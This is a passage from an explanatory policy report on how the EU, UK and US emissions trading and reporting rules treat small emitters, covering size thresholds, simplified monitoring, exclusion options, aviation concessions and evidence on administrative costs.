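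The deterrent effect of verification is even harder to estimate, because the available figures come from a system in which every operator expects to be checked. In 2024, authorities in nine countries penalised 31 installations out of 8,704 for surrendering too few allowances. Authorities also rejected 37 verified reports, 30 of them in France. These numbers could mean that operators are careful because of verification, that they would be careful anyway, or that authorities miss violations and errors. The level of scrutiny also varied, with Sweden analysing 5 per cent of its reports in detail and more than a dozen countries analysing all of theirs. To measure deterrence, a government would have to stop checking some randomly chosen sites and later find out how much they had actually emitted.

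Governments also use the data in emissions reports to set the cap and to notice when a site outgrows an exemption. Four excluded installations had to rejoin the EU ETS in 2024 because their emissions had passed the limit, and detecting this required continued measurement. The data have no market price, and a regulator probably learns far more from the first few hundred reports from an industry than from the last few hundred.

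The line also affects fairness between competitors. Suppose one brickworks emits 24,000 tonnes and another 26,000, and sites below 25,000 have no obligations. If neither receives free allowances, the larger one pays €1.68 million a year at the 2024 price and the smaller one pays nothing. The €20,000 cost of administration is trivial by comparison. The gap would push the larger brickworks to cut output by 4 per cent or to build its next kiln as a separate company. Betz and colleagues considered leaving small sites wholly unregulated but rejected the idea for these reasons and because it would distort competition in ways EU law doesn't accept. They noted that the EU instead asks for "equivalent measures" from sites that leave the market, and that equivalence is hard to define when the allowance price keeps changing.

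Small companies may see no benefit in any of this. Betz and colleagues had heard of some that would rather pay the penalty for every tonne than deal with the rules. Paying it would not have exempted them, because they would still have owed the allowances and could have lost their licences.

### Lines in use

Regulators have drawn their lines in different places and in different units.

| Rule | Line | Below the line |
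|---|---|---|
| EU ETS, entry for sites that burn fuel | 20 megawatts of capacity | Outside the system |
| EU ETS, Article 27 | 25,000 tonnes a year | Country may exclude the site if other measures apply |
| EU ETS, Article 27a | 2,500 tonnes a year, or a back-up unit running up to 300 hours | Country may exclude the site on conditions |
| US federal reporting rule of 2009 | 25,000 tonnes a year for many industries | No report |
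| California's reporting rule | 10,000 tonnes a year for many industries | No report |
| EU border levy | 50 tonnes of goods a year per importer | No levy or report |

Articles 27 and 27a exist because the burden on smaller installations was "disproportionately large", in the words of the UK government's impact assessment for its own version of the two articles. The threshold was set more by negotiation than by calculation. Betz and colleagues, writing while the law was being finished, described a limit of 10,000 tonnes for sites of up to 25 megawatts. The limit is now 25,000 tonnes. Under the formula above, that change lowers the cost for a site at the limit from about €2 a tonne to €0.83, and neither figure is a natural cutoff.

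The 25,000-tonne line in the United States serves another purpose. The federal rule requires companies to report their emissions but not to pay for them, so its benefit is almost entirely the data it collects. Before adopting the line in 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency compared thresholds of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes. It expected the 25,000-tonne line to cover about 10,000 facilities and 85 per cent of national emissions. That share includes emissions from fuel burned by suppliers' customers, which the suppliers report. A 10,000-tonne line would have added thousands of sites but very little coverage, while a 100,000-tonne line would have left out too many emissions for a programme meant to inform later policy. The agency also required some industries, such as cement and oil refining, to report at any size, since nearly all of their plants are large. In September 2025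 it proposed ending the programme for most industries, on the view that the data were not worth the burden.

California uses two thresholds. Companies there report their emissions once they reach 10,000 tonnes and join the state's carbon market at 25,000. This costs more than a single threshold, but it gives the regulator data on the sites most likely to enter the market before they do so.

The clearest example of a threshold chosen to cover a set share of emissions is in the EU's border levy, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Since 2025, importers of no more than 50 tonnes of these goods a year have been exempt. The European Commission estimated that this would exempt about 182,000 importers, or 90 per cent of them, and still cover more than 99 per cent of the emissions. The law requires the Commission to adjust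 the threshold if coverage drifts from 99 per cent. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a steel importer at the limit brings in goods with 100 tonnes of emissions, worth about €6,500 at the 2024 allowance price.

The levy is on emissions, but the exemption threshold is in tonnes of goods because an importer already has the weight on its customs declarations. If the threshold were in emissions, a small importer would have to get emissions data from a foreign steelworks to find out whether it was exempt.

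### Capacity or emissions

The 20-megawatt rule has the same advantage, because a boiler's capacity is known before it burns any fuel and rarely changes. An operator can read the plate on its equipment to tell whether the EU ETS applies.

Capacity is a poor guide to emissions, though. A hospital with 25 megawatts of gas boilers, most of them kept in reserve, might run the equivalent of 200 hours a year at full load and emit about 1,000 tonnes. A factory with a single 18-megawatt boiler running 8,000 hours a year would emit about 29,000 tonnes. Yet the system covers only the hospital. Betz and colleagues blamed the counting of reserve capacity for bringing in so many small installations, including hospitals and prisons, and suggested that a threshold based directly on emissions would work better.

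According to undated European Commission slides on reforming the rule, the EU's older pollution permits started at 50 megawatts, and moving to 20 brought in many more installations. The rule adds together the units on a site because a company could otherwise stay out by installing three 15-megawatt boilers. This prevents avoidance but also brings in sites with many small burners. The changes the Commission considered included ignoring units below 3, 5 or 10 megawatts, adding units together only where the total passes 40 megawatts, and dropping the addition rule altogether.

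Emissions are closer than capacity to what a carbon market is meant to limit, but they have drawbacks as a criterion. A site has to monitor its emissions to prove that it is below the threshold. Output also varies, so a paper mill near a 25,000-tonne threshold could leave the market in a weak year and return in a strong one, needing a new permit each time it returned. Operators also have an ongoing incentive to keep their emissions under the threshold, whereas a capacity threshold influences them only when they buy equipment.

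A capacity threshold can also penalize a company for cutting its emissions. For example, a factory that replaces half of its gas boilers with electric ones could fall below 20 megawatts and drop out of the system, losing any free allowances it could have sold. The consolidated directive on EUR-Lex now requires countries to offer such a site the choice of staying in beyond the current five-year period.

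The EU uses capacity to determine which sites enter the system, because it is easy to check, and emissions to determine which may leave, because they are closer to what the system is meant to limit. This lets the hospital leave but does not bring in the 18-megawatt factory. To cover that site, the EU would have to lower the capacity threshold or charge for the factory's fuel in some other way.

### Charging the fuel supplier

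Carbon markets can require allowances from the companies that sell fuel (an upstream system) or from those that burn it (a downstream system). The EU ETS is downstream, while the Swedish carbon tax is applied upstream.

If one gas company supplies 100 factories like the food factory, with combined emissions of about a million tonnes, a hundred separate reports would cost about €2 million a year. A single report by the gas company, at the same F and v, would cost about €50,000. The factories would pay the carbon price through their gas bills and would not need a monitoring plan, a verifier or a registry account.

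In theory both systems lead to the same emissions cuts, because the supplier passes the price on and the factory reacts to it as it would to the price of an allowance. Betz and colleagues cautioned that in practice the result depends on how suppliers pass the cost on, such as whether bills rise faster than they fall. They also saw it as an advantage that an upstream system would remove the incentive to split a site in two, since the fuel costs the same either way.

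Emissions can't always be calculated from fuel sales, however. More than half of the carbon dioxide from a cement works comes from the limestone it heats rather than from fuel, and sales records don't show whether a customer captures and stores carbon. If a large site already pays for its own emissions downstream, someone also has to make sure that it isn't charged again through its fuel. Upstream charging therefore suits boilers, vehicles and home heating much better than heavy industry, and most small emitters in the EU ETS are covered because of their boilers.

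### Why the 20-megawatt line stayed

The EU has already legislated for an upstream system, ETS2, alongside the existing one. This second carbon market covers fuel used in buildings, road transport and small industry, and is due to be fully operational in 2028. ETS2 settled the question of the 20-megawatt threshold in the European Commission's 2026 review of the EU ETS.

The European Commission had consulted on the capacity threshold, and its impact assessment examined lowering it to include more small installations. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, the Commission declined to do so, saying that a lower threshold "would not be proportionate" because ETS2 will cover most of the emissions concerned.

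The size threshold for including emitters in a carbon market should depend on what the alternative costs. In Betz and colleagues' model, deeper emissions cuts justify including more sites, and the EU has since committed to cutting net emissions by 90 per cent from their 1990 level by 2040. On that reasoning alone, the threshold should be lower. But the model's alternative to the market was a standard that cost a small site €14,000 a year. If a fuel supplier instead files the report and passes on a carbon price, the factory's own administrative cost is close to zero, and much of the benefit of including it in the market disappears.

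The Commission applied similar reasoning elsewhere in the same proposal. It proposed including municipal waste incinerators, which emit around 40 million tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year and face no dedicated climate policy in most member states. The general limit for shipping is 5,000 gross tonnes, a measure of a ship's volume, but the Commission proposed including certain kinds of vessel down to 400 because it was worried about evasion and unfair competition between ships on either side of the limit. For airlines, by contrast, it proposed raising the threshold below which operators may use simplified reporting, and replacing a test based on whether an operator is commercial with one based only on emissions.

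The case for keeping the 20-megawatt line is weakened by its reliance on ETS2, which has already been delayed and has not yet started. ETS2 will also have its own price, so a factory with 19 megawatts of boilers may pay a different amount per tonne than a competitor with 21. The Commission said "most" of the emissions would be covered, so some would fall outside both markets. It expects to review ETS2 by 2029 and to assess by 2031 whether its sectors could join the main system, and the line will probably be reconsidered then.

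The decision is also only a proposal. Parliament, the member states and the Commission aim to agree on the whole package in the first quarter of 2027. Member states were still divided in late November, when Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026) reported that eight of them had joined forces against calls for delay.

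## Which duties small emitters are spared

A small site in the EU carbon market can stay in as an installation with low emissions and do less monitoring, or its government can exclude it under Article 27 or Article 27a of the EU ETS Directive. A site that stays in still pays a verifier every year and hands over an allowance for every tonne it emits. An excluded site needs no allowances, but under Article 27 its government must replace them with another climate measure.

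| Duty | Full installation | Installation with low emissions | Excluded under Article 27 | Excluded under Article 27a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Full plan, subject to approval | Simplified plan, if the authority agrees | National rules, which must reveal whether the site reaches 25,000 tonnes | Simplified monitoring, which must reveal whether the site reaches 2,500 tonnes |
| Risk assessment | Operator submits it | Operator need not submit it | National rules | None under EU law |
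| Accuracy level | Higher tiers for larger sites | Lowest tier is usually enough | National rules | None under EU law |
| Proof of measurement uncertainty | Operator submits it | Operator need not submit it | National rules | None under EU law |
| Improvement report after a verifier's recommendations | Yes | No | National rules | None under EU law |
| Outside verification | Every year | Every year | National rules | None under EU law |
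| Verifier's site visit | Normally every year; the authority must approve a waiver | Verifier may waive it without approval | National rules | None under EU law |
| Surrender of allowances | One per tonne | One per tonne | None, but equivalent measures apply | None |

### Staying in with lighter monitoring

Under Article 47 of the European Commission's monitoring regulation, an installation qualifies for lighter rules as a low emitter if its verified emissions averaged less than 25,000 tonnes a year over the previous trading period. The current period runs from 2021 to 2030, so for most sites the average covers 2013 to 2020.

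New sites have no such record, and some older ones have changed their equipment or operations too much for the old figures to apply. In these cases the operator can use a forecast showing that emissions will stay below 25,000 tonnes a year for the next five years. The regulation requires the forecast to be conservative, meaning that its assumptions must not lead to an underestimate. Suppose the food factory takes over another plant's production and expects to run its boilers for 3,000 to 5,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. It would emit about 15,100 tonnes at 3,000 hours and 25,200 at 5,000. A conservative forecast would assume 5,000 hours, so the factory would fail the test.

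Both calculations leave out carbon dioxide from biomass that meets the EU's sustainability criteria. They include carbon dioxide that a site captures and sends elsewhere, so a large plant cannot qualify by piping its emissions away.

An operator that passes the test no longer has to send the authority the documents normally required with a monitoring plan, including the risk assessment and the proof of measurement uncertainty. It may work out its fuel use from purchase records and an estimate of changes in stock. This mainly helps operators that burn oil from a tank, since a site on the gas grid has no stock. An operator with a tank can add up the delivery notes, estimate how full the tank was at the start and end of the year, and leave the error in that estimate out of its calculations.

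The operator may also use the lowest accuracy tier without proving that a better method would cost too much. For fuel quantity, that tier allows an uncertainty of ±7.5 per cent. At the food factory this would be 757 tonnes, worth about €49,000 at the 2024 allowance price. The real error is likely to be much smaller, because the gas company's meter already provides more accurate data, and the operator must use such data where it can get them without extra effort.

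An installation with low emissions can have its fuel analysed by any technically competent laboratory that can show how it assures the quality of its results. When a verifier recommends improvements, the operator also does not have to send the authority a report on what it will do about them, although operators of other installations do.

Under Article 47, small operators don't have to submit a risk assessment, but they still have to do one. A separate article requires every operator, with no exception for small sites, to have a control system, which includes assessing where errors could arise. For the simplest plants, though, the authority can do most of this work itself.

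The European Commission's *Exemplar Simplified Monitoring Plan in accordance with MRR Article 13* (2016) shows how this works at a plant very like the food factory. The plan is about three pages long and was written under the previous version of the monitoring regulation. The plant burns gas from the grid, plus small amounts of gas oil and propane, mainly for emergency generators. Staff take the fuel quantities from suppliers' invoices and the emission factors from the country's official greenhouse gas inventory.

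The plan names two posts, a plant manager and an EU ETS coordinator, and one person may hold both. Its two written procedures require the coordinator to check regularly that the plan still fits the site and to keep the invoices and calculations for the verifier. An installation under the full rules needs written procedures for at least seven kinds of control, from the calibration of meters to the supervision of contractors.

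Before approving a simplified plan, the authority does its own short risk assessment, which can cover a whole group of similar plants. There is little to assess at a gas-fired site, because national law controls the accuracy of the supplier's meter and the operator has no reason to tamper with it.

This argument depends on how simple a site is and hardly at all on its size, so the Commission's guidance also lets larger emitters use simplified plans if the risk assessment supports it. A power station with one gas supply may be a better candidate than a small chemical works with six fuels. Article 47 does not allow its simplified plans at sites where nitrous oxide emissions count, such as nitric acid plants, however little they emit.

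A site that emits more than 25,000 tonnes in any year must promptly tell the authority and submit a revised monitoring plan for approval. However, the authority must let the operator keep simplified monitoring if the operator shows that the site had not passed the limit in the past five reporting years and will not do so again from the next year on. A paper mill that emits 26,000 tonnes in one exceptionally busy year can therefore keep its old plan.

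### The verifier and the site visit

Small emitters still need a verifier under Article 47. This limits how much they can save, because the verifier's fee is among a small plant's biggest costs.

Installations with low emissions can more easily avoid a verifier's site visit. Under the EU's separate verification regulation, as adopted in 2018, a verifier may skip the visit if its risk analysis supports doing so and it can see all the relevant data remotely. The authority must also approve this at most installations, but not at those with low emissions. The verifier cannot skip visits indefinitely, and it must visit any site that is new to it. These rules may change, since the European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle* page lists amendments to the regulation from June 2025 and new guidance on site visits from July 2026.

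A remote verifier could still check the food factory's bills and arithmetic, but it could not look for equipment missing from the plan. At a site where gas accounts for nearly all the emissions, the missing equipment would usually add little to the total.

### Leaving under Article 27

The conditions for taking a site out of the market are stricter. *Article 27 Exclusion of small installations subject to equivalent measures*, a copy of the provision in the legal database Better Regulation, requires reported emissions below 25,000 tonnes in each of the three years before the government notifies the European Commission, so one high year disqualifies a site whatever its average. A site that burns fuel must also have less than 35 megawatts of capacity, a limit that does not apply to sites classed as installations with low emissions.

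The government must consult the operator but makes the decision itself. It must name each excluded site to the Commission and specify the measures that will make an equivalent contribution to cutting emissions, by the time it submits its list of installations for the next five-year period. The list for 2026 to 2030 was due in September 2024, so a company that wants to leave now must generally wait for the next one, in 2029.

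Article 27 does not define an equivalent measure. It could be a tax on the site's fuel or a limit on its emissions, and Betz and colleagues' objection that equivalence is hard to pin down while the allowance price keeps moving applies to both. The European Commission's July 2026 proposal leaves Articles 27 and 27a unchanged, but it contains a more exact version of the idea for municipal waste incinerators, which would join the market from 2031. A country could keep them out until the end of 2035 if it met two of three conditions:

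- It has an equivalent national carbon tax, at a rate above the year's average auction price for allowances.
- It is on track to meet the EU's targets for recycling municipal waste.
- It is on track to meet the EU's target for reducing landfill.

Even this version would not guarantee equal treatment, because a country could qualify on recycling and landfill alone, without a carbon price on its incinerators.

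An excluded installation goes back into the market if it emits 25,000 tonnes or more in a single year or if its equivalent measures lapse. Unlike Article 47, this rule makes no exception for an unusual year. The difference makes sense, because an installation with low emissions pays for its extra tonnes even in a year when it outgrows its monitoring plan, while an excluded installation's extra tonnes fall outside the cap.

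### Leaving under Article 27a

*Article 27a Optional exclusion of installations emitting less than 2 500 tonnes* lets a government exclude the smallest sites without any equivalent measure. A site qualifies if it reported less than 2,500 tonnes, not counting biomass, in each of the three preceding years. The food factory's boilers would emit 2,500 tonnes by burning about 1.2 million cubic metres of gas, a quarter of what the factory burns now.

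The government must tell the Commission which sites it is excluding, publish the information and keep simplified monitoring in place. If a site reaches 2,500 tonnes in any calendar year, it returns to the market. From the year it returns, it gets any free allowances it is entitled to, and the government deducts them from the quantity it would otherwise auction.

Excluded installations face no other measure in place of allowances, so a site that gets no free allowances has a lot to lose by crossing the limit. At the 2024 price, such a site would pay about €162,000 for emitting 2,499 tonnes if it were in the market, and nothing if it were excluded. A company near the limit therefore has a much stronger reason to watch its gas use in December than the saving in paperwork alone would give it.

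Article 27a also lets governments exempt reserve and backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours a year in each of the three preceding years, though EU law does not require them to. The data centres mentioned in Panteia's study, which emit only from backup generators, might qualify.

### Hospitals and small emitters in the UK

The UK kept both kinds of exclusion when it set up its own trading system. One scheme, which follows Article 27, is open to hospitals and to other sites under 25,000 tonnes and 35 megawatts. The regulator sets each site a yearly emissions target, and the operator pays a penalty for tonnes above it instead of surrendering an allowance for every tonne. A site with a target of 9,500 tonnes that emitted 10,098 would pay for 598. Each site still needs a permit, a monitoring plan and an annual report, but the operator may sign a declaration that the report is correct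 instead of hiring a verifier.

*Ultra-small emitters* (2020), a schedule to the UK's emissions trading order, sets out the rules for the smallest sites. The limit is 2,499 tonnes a year, again excluding biomass. For the current period, 2026 to 2030, operators had to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2025, and the authorities had until 17 October to publish the final list. An operator could apply for ultra-small status or for the hospital and small emitter scheme, but not both.

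To qualify, a site had to have started its regulated activity by the beginning of 2021 and stayed within the limit in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A boiler house that opened in 2022 has to wait for the next period, even if it burns little fuel. Emissions in 2024 did not count, so a site that had exceeded the limit by the time it applied could still get on the list.

An ultra-small emitter has no target and surrenders no allowances. It only has to monitor its emissions under the last plan the regulator approved and keep that plan up to date. It doesn't have to report changes to the plan or get them approved. It must contact the regulator only if its emissions pass the limit, by 31 March of the following year.

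Ultra-small sites still face some verification. A site that was already ultra-small in the previous period and wanted to stay on the list needed a verifier to check its figures for the three qualifying years and to visit at least once in the period. One round of checking therefore covered five years of exemption. Errors also matter little, because the whole site emits less than a large power station's permitted measurement error.

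A site that exceeds the limit stays exempt for longer than an EU site would. If it emits 2,700 tonnes in 2026, for example, the operator tells the regulator by 31 March 2027, the regulator sends a formal notice later that year, and the site needs a permit from 1 January 2028. The operator has 14 days from the notice to ask for a hospital or small emitter permit instead of a full one. A site that first exceeds the limit in 2029 or 2030 keeps its exempt status until the period ends, presumably because moving it for a year or less would not be worth the trouble.

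### Small aircraft operators

Aircraft operators have the most generous concession of any group still in the EU market. They do not have to measure fuel flight by flight, because Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, already knows which aircraft flew where. Its small emitters tool estimates the fuel burned from the distance between airports.

Under Article 55 of the monitoring regulation, an operator may use the tool if it meets any one of these conditions:

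- It makes fewer than 243 flights, or about two a day, in each of three consecutive four-month periods.
- Its total emissions are under 25,000 tonnes a year.
- It emits under 3,000 tonnes a year on the routes for which it owes allowances.

If a small emitter uses a tool to estimate its emissions, its monitoring plan needs to contain only the operator's details, evidence that it is below the limit and the name of the tool. If it exceeds the limit, the same rules apply as for an installation with low emissions, including the exception for one unusual year. The European Commission must approve any such tool and apply correction factors for errors in its model, and the tool must avoid underestimating emissions.

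Aircraft operators under 25,000 tonnes can also have Eurocontrol generate their whole annual report from its own flight records, and can submit it without hiring a verifier, according to the European Commission. They still have to surrender their allowances. A verifier mainly checks figures that a company has supplied about itself, and here Eurocontrol supplies them. The same waiver would be much harder to justify at a factory, which reports its own figures.

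The July 2026 proposal would open this option to more airlines. It keeps the 25,000-tonne test but raises the limit for emissions that require allowances from 3,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The change would mainly help airlines that fly a lot elsewhere but little within Europe. An airline that emits 400,000 tonnes in total, 6,000 of them on routes the market covers, currently has to monitor its fuel in full and pay a verifier. Under the proposal, it could use Eurocontrol's figures instead.

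Part of the increase would only offset wider coverage. From 2029 to 2032 the proposal would also charge for many flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. According to *EU-ETS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, these would probably include Istanbul, Dubai and Riyadh. An airline that flies to those cities would have more covered emissions even if it flew no more than before.

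The Commission also wants to bring more small operators into the market. Some, including many that fly business jets, are now exempt because they make few flights. The proposal would replace that exemption with a single, lower emissions threshold for all operators. The Commission would offer the newcomers the simplified route because they have little administrative capacity, and it argues that Eurocontrol's tool has become accurate enough to rely on after years of use.

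Clyde & Co read one clause as exempting operators that emit under 10,000 tonnes on flights between countries. The draft wording appears to do the opposite, exempting long flights except those by operators under 10,000 tonnes. The explanation given is that these operators are outside the international aviation offsetting scheme and should therefore contribute through the EU's carbon market. If that reading is right, a small business jet company would have to pay for its emissions on long flights while a large airline would not, though the small company would have very little paperwork.

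EBAA, the European business aviation association, objects to the Commission's claim that business aircraft have "largely been exempted". It says most of its member operators have been reporting emissions and buying allowances for years. It also complains that the proposal would exclude business flights from allowances meant to support sustainable fuel. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal on the current timetable, the new aviation rules would apply from 2029.

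### The food factory's choice

At 10,098 tonnes and 25 megawatts, the food factory is too large for Article 27a but meets the size tests for Article 27. If its government offers exclusion for the next period, the company has to decide whether to accept it or stay in the system with simplified monitoring.

If the factory stayed in the emissions trading system, it could skip a few documents and perhaps the verifier's visit. It would still pay the verifier and buy allowances for any emissions its free allowances did not cover.

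The cost of leaving depends on the equivalent measure. The table leaves out administrative costs. It assumes that the factory would receive 3,000 free allowances if it stayed, and would face either a UK-style target of 9,500 tonnes or a national tax at the 2024 allowance price if it left.

| Option | What the factory pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in with simplified monitoring | 7,098 tonnes | €459,700 |
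| Leave, with a target | 598 tonnes above the target | €38,700 |
| Leave, with a tax on every tonne | 10,098 tonnes | €653,900 |

Paperwork hardly affects the comparison. Betz and colleagues estimate that a small site saves €7,000 a year on administration outside the market, enough to buy only 108 allowances. If the factory's free allowances exceeded its target by more than that, it would be better off staying in the market despite the paperwork. In the table they fall 6,500 short of the target, so the company would leave the market if it faced a target instead, but not if it faced a tax.

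The target also changes what the factory gains by cutting emissions. If it paid for better insulation that cut its emissions by 1,000 tonnes a year, it would save €64,760 in the market but €38,700 under the target, because the last 402 tonnes of the cut would be below the level at which it already pays nothing.

Growth would be riskier for the factory outside the market. It would reach 25,000 tonnes if it ran its boilers for about 4,950 hours a year, two and a half times as long as now. It would then have to improve its monitoring plan if it were in the market, or go back to buying allowances for most of its emissions if it were outside, possibly after a single busy year. Adding a 10-megawatt boiler, even as a spare, would bring its capacity to 35 megawatts, and it would lose the right to exclusion at the next listing. As an installation with low emissions, it could add the same boiler and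 keep its lighter rules as long as its emissions stayed low.

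## What the lighter rules saved and what they gave up

From 2013 to 2020, the UK let hospitals and plants emitting under 25,000 tonnes leave the main EU ETS for a scheme without compulsory verification. Talbot's survey of 2014 costs also covered the 229 installations that left. Over the eight years, they spent an average of £7,319 a year on administration, compared with £22,214 for the 763 installations in the main scheme. On those figures, leaving cut administrative costs by two thirds.

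### Why the headline saving is too large

The main-scheme average of £22,214 includes refineries, large power stations and oil rigs, which were too big to leave the scheme. Their fuel sampling and meter calibration raise the average, but a small factory that stayed in the main scheme would not have paid for that work. Talbot's survey can also be used to compare sites of similar size, although it has only a few dozen answers.

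| Comparison | Opted out | Main scheme | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites, yearly average over 2013–2020 | £7,319 | £22,214 | £14,895 |
| Single sites under 25,000 tonnes, first year | £13,214 | £17,752 | £4,538 |
| Opted-out sites against main-scheme sites of 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes, first year | £13,214 | £18,449 | £5,235 |
| The same, without the tasks that only the main scheme requires | £13,214 | £13,817 | £603 |

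Among sites under 25,000 tonnes, the opted-out ones paid £2.19 a tonne and the others £2.83. The saving is about a quarter, but with 21 sites in one group and 18 in the other, it could be due to chance. The gap between opted-out sites and the whole main scheme is statistically significant, but much of it is due to differences in site size.

The last row of the table is the best reason to think that the small saving is real. When Talbot excluded verification and the other tasks that opted-out sites could skip, the two groups spent nearly the same amount. Those tasks cost the larger sites about £4,600, which is plausible given that verification alone averaged £3,925 a year in the main scheme.

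Operators chose which scheme to join, so even the like-for-like gap may differ from what a typical site would save by leaving. For example, a company that already paid one verifier to check several plants had less to gain from taking one plant out.

The UK government forecast that the opt-out would save £39 million. Multiplying the raw gap of £14,895 by 229 sites and eight years gives about £27 million. The like-for-like gap of £4,538 gives about £8 million, and even that assumes the whole gap recurs every year, although first-year costs include some set-up work. To reach £39 million, each site would have had to save about £21,300 a year, more than the average small plant in the main scheme spent even in its first year. The forecast presumably assumed that more sites would leave or that they started with higher costs.

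Opted-out sites saved mostly by spending less on outside firms, which cost them £725 a year against £9,871 in the main scheme. Some still hired a verifier voluntarily. The regulator's annual fee hardly changed, and at £2,676 it made up about 41 per cent of an opted-out site's yearly costs. Waiving the fee would have saved each site more than one and a half times as much as dropping the extra tasks did, but taxpayers would then have paid for the regulator's work.

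Opted-out sites spent an average of £3,135, half of their set-up costs, on finding out what the new scheme required and whether they qualified. They produced 1 per cent of the emissions in the two schemes Talbot studied but bore 10 per cent of the administrative cost.

The evidence for aircraft operators is weaker still. Operators under the full rules reported average costs of £14,700 a year, and those using simplified procedures reported £9,300, just over a third less. The first figure comes from 5 operators out of 55 and the second from 11 out of 106. Operators on the simplified rules also reported higher set-up costs, £9,400 against £7,800, which makes little sense unless one or two unusual firms distorted the averages. Respondents chose which of the two questionnaires applied to them, so some may have filled in the wrong one. Airlines on the full rules are also generally bigger, so part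 of the gap in annual costs would exist whatever the rules were.

### How many sites have left

In 2024, 15 of the 30 countries with active sites in the EU ETS excluded small installations, according to the European Commission. The 621 sites they excluded emitted 3.5 million tonnes, equal to 0.3 per cent of the emissions still covered. Another 4,872 sites under 25,000 tonnes stayed in the system, so about one small site in nine was excluded.

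Talbot estimated from 2014 data that 3 per cent of EU ETS emissions would leave the scheme if every country offered the exclusion and every site under 25,000 tonnes took it. Doubling the limit to 50,000 tonnes would raise that to 6 per cent. The estimate ignores the 35-megawatt capacity limit, which keeps some sites from qualifying, but actual take-up is only about a tenth of the estimated 3 per cent.

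The rules probably explain much of the low take-up. Half of the governments do not offer exclusion, so their sites cannot leave. The capacity limit shuts out sites with large boilers that they rarely use, which is why Talbot suggested raising or removing it.

Higher carbon prices have also made the saving less important. The like-for-like saving of £4,538 would have bought more than 1,200 allowances at the 2013 price but fewer than 100 at the 2024 price. Free allowances, and the target or tax that applies outside the market, now matter far more to an operator's decision than paperwork does.

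Simplifying the rules for small emitters within the carbon market reaches far more companies than letting them leave it, since no government has to design a substitute for the carbon price. All 4,872 sites classed as installations with low emissions can use lighter monitoring, as can the 168 aircraft operators, 43 per cent of the total, that qualified as small emitters in 2024.

### What can go wrong

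An operator that signs its own declaration can make an honest mistake that nobody notices. If the food factory's coordinator leaves out one month's gas bill, a verifier would probably find the gap. Without a verifier, the regulator would find the error only by inspecting the site or comparing the total with the gas company's records.

If all 621 excluded sites under-reported by 10 per cent, the missing emissions would be 350,000 tonnes, only 0.03 per cent of what the system covers. Five power stations emitting 5 million tonnes each could together misstate their emissions by slightly more than that and still meet the strictest standard for fuel meters. The comparison slightly understates the possible effect of under-reporting by small sites, because meter errors at different plants partly cancel out and deliberate under-reporting does not.

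A government that drops verification can no longer find out how common such errors are. It could recover most of that knowledge by sending verifiers to a random sample of the excluded sites. Checking 5 per cent of them would take 31 visits a year and, at Talbot's average verification cost, about £120,000, or less than £200 for each excluded site. The Swedish tax agency already audits fuel companies at random.

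Exclusion can also distort the statistics. If 50 sites of average size leave the market, its reported emissions fall by about 280,000 tonnes even though no site has burned less gas. An analyst who doesn't know about the change will mistake the drop for progress. The UK's ultra-small emitters file no annual report, so the analyst would have to estimate their emissions from fuel statistics or old data.

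The jump in costs at the 2,500-tonne limit in Article 27a gives excluded sites a strong reason to stay just below it. Suppose an excluded bakery without free allowances is on course to emit 2,600 tonnes. If it re-entered the market, it would owe about €168,000 at the 2024 price. Cutting 101 tonnes would avoid the whole bill, so the bakery could justify paying up to €1,667 per tonne cut, about 26 times the allowance price. It might also make the cut by turning away orders in December.

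If companies behave like this, the data will show unusually many sites just under the limit and unusually few just over it, a pattern economists call bunching. An analyst could test for it by comparing the number of sites emitting between 2,300 and 2,500 tonnes with the number emitting between 2,500 and 2,700. If the limit had no effect, the lower band should have only slightly more sites, because small sites are more common. The test needs figures for excluded sites as well as for those in the market, so a government that stops collecting reports from sites below the limit can no longer see whether the limit is changing behaviour.

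Charging a site only for the tonnes above the limit would remove most of the incentive. The bakery would then owe about €6,500 for its extra 101 tonnes. The UK's targets for small emitters work this way.

During the 2013–2020 phase, UK operators could opt out only once, at the start, so sites that shrank later had to keep following the full rules. Respondents told Talbot that many sites had since become eligible but could not switch, and Talbot recommended letting them leave during the phase. A plant that fell below 25,000 tonnes in 2014 faced six more years of full duties, which would have cost it about £27,000 more than the lighter rules at the like-for-like cost gap. By contrast, a site that outgrows its exclusion has to return to the market. Governments have some reason for this asymmetry, since operators free to leave in any year would do so whenever allowances became expensive.

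### The US proposal to stop collecting the data

Excluded sites in Europe still have to measure their emissions, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed ending most of its reporting programme. About 8,200 companies and sites report under that programme, according to *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*, a news item from the National Association of Manufacturers.

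EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (September 2025) would end mandatory reporting for 46 of the 47 categories of emitters and suppliers, all except oil and gas. Congress required the oil and gas data in 2022 as the basis for a charge on methane, then postponed the charge to 2034. The agency would suspend most oil and gas reporting until then and end it permanently for gas distribution companies.

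The EPA gave two reasons. First, it argued that the Clean Air Act lets it demand information only for certain purposes, such as setting emission standards or detecting violations, and that for many industries it had never shown a clear intention to use the data for those purposes. Second, it found that the programme imposed "significant cost on the regulated community". It added that companies could keep measuring their emissions if they wished, and that states and other federal agencies could find "more efficient and potentially more accurate methods" of getting the figures they needed.

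The cost argument is weakest for the largest sites. European surveys put the cost of monitoring, reporting and verification at a few cents a tonne for a plant emitting a million tonnes, yet the US proposal would lift the burden from such a plant as well as from one just over the 25,000-tonne threshold. If the agency was worried mainly about small reporters, it could have raised the threshold, an option it had studied in 2009.

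Many of the companies that would no longer have to report asked the EPA to keep the programme, in whole or in part. *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a July 2026 review by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives two of their reasons. They need emissions data to comply with foreign laws, and they want to show customers that American products have a low carbon footprint. When a steelmaker sells to Europe, for instance, its customer must pay the EU's border levy on the steel's emissions.

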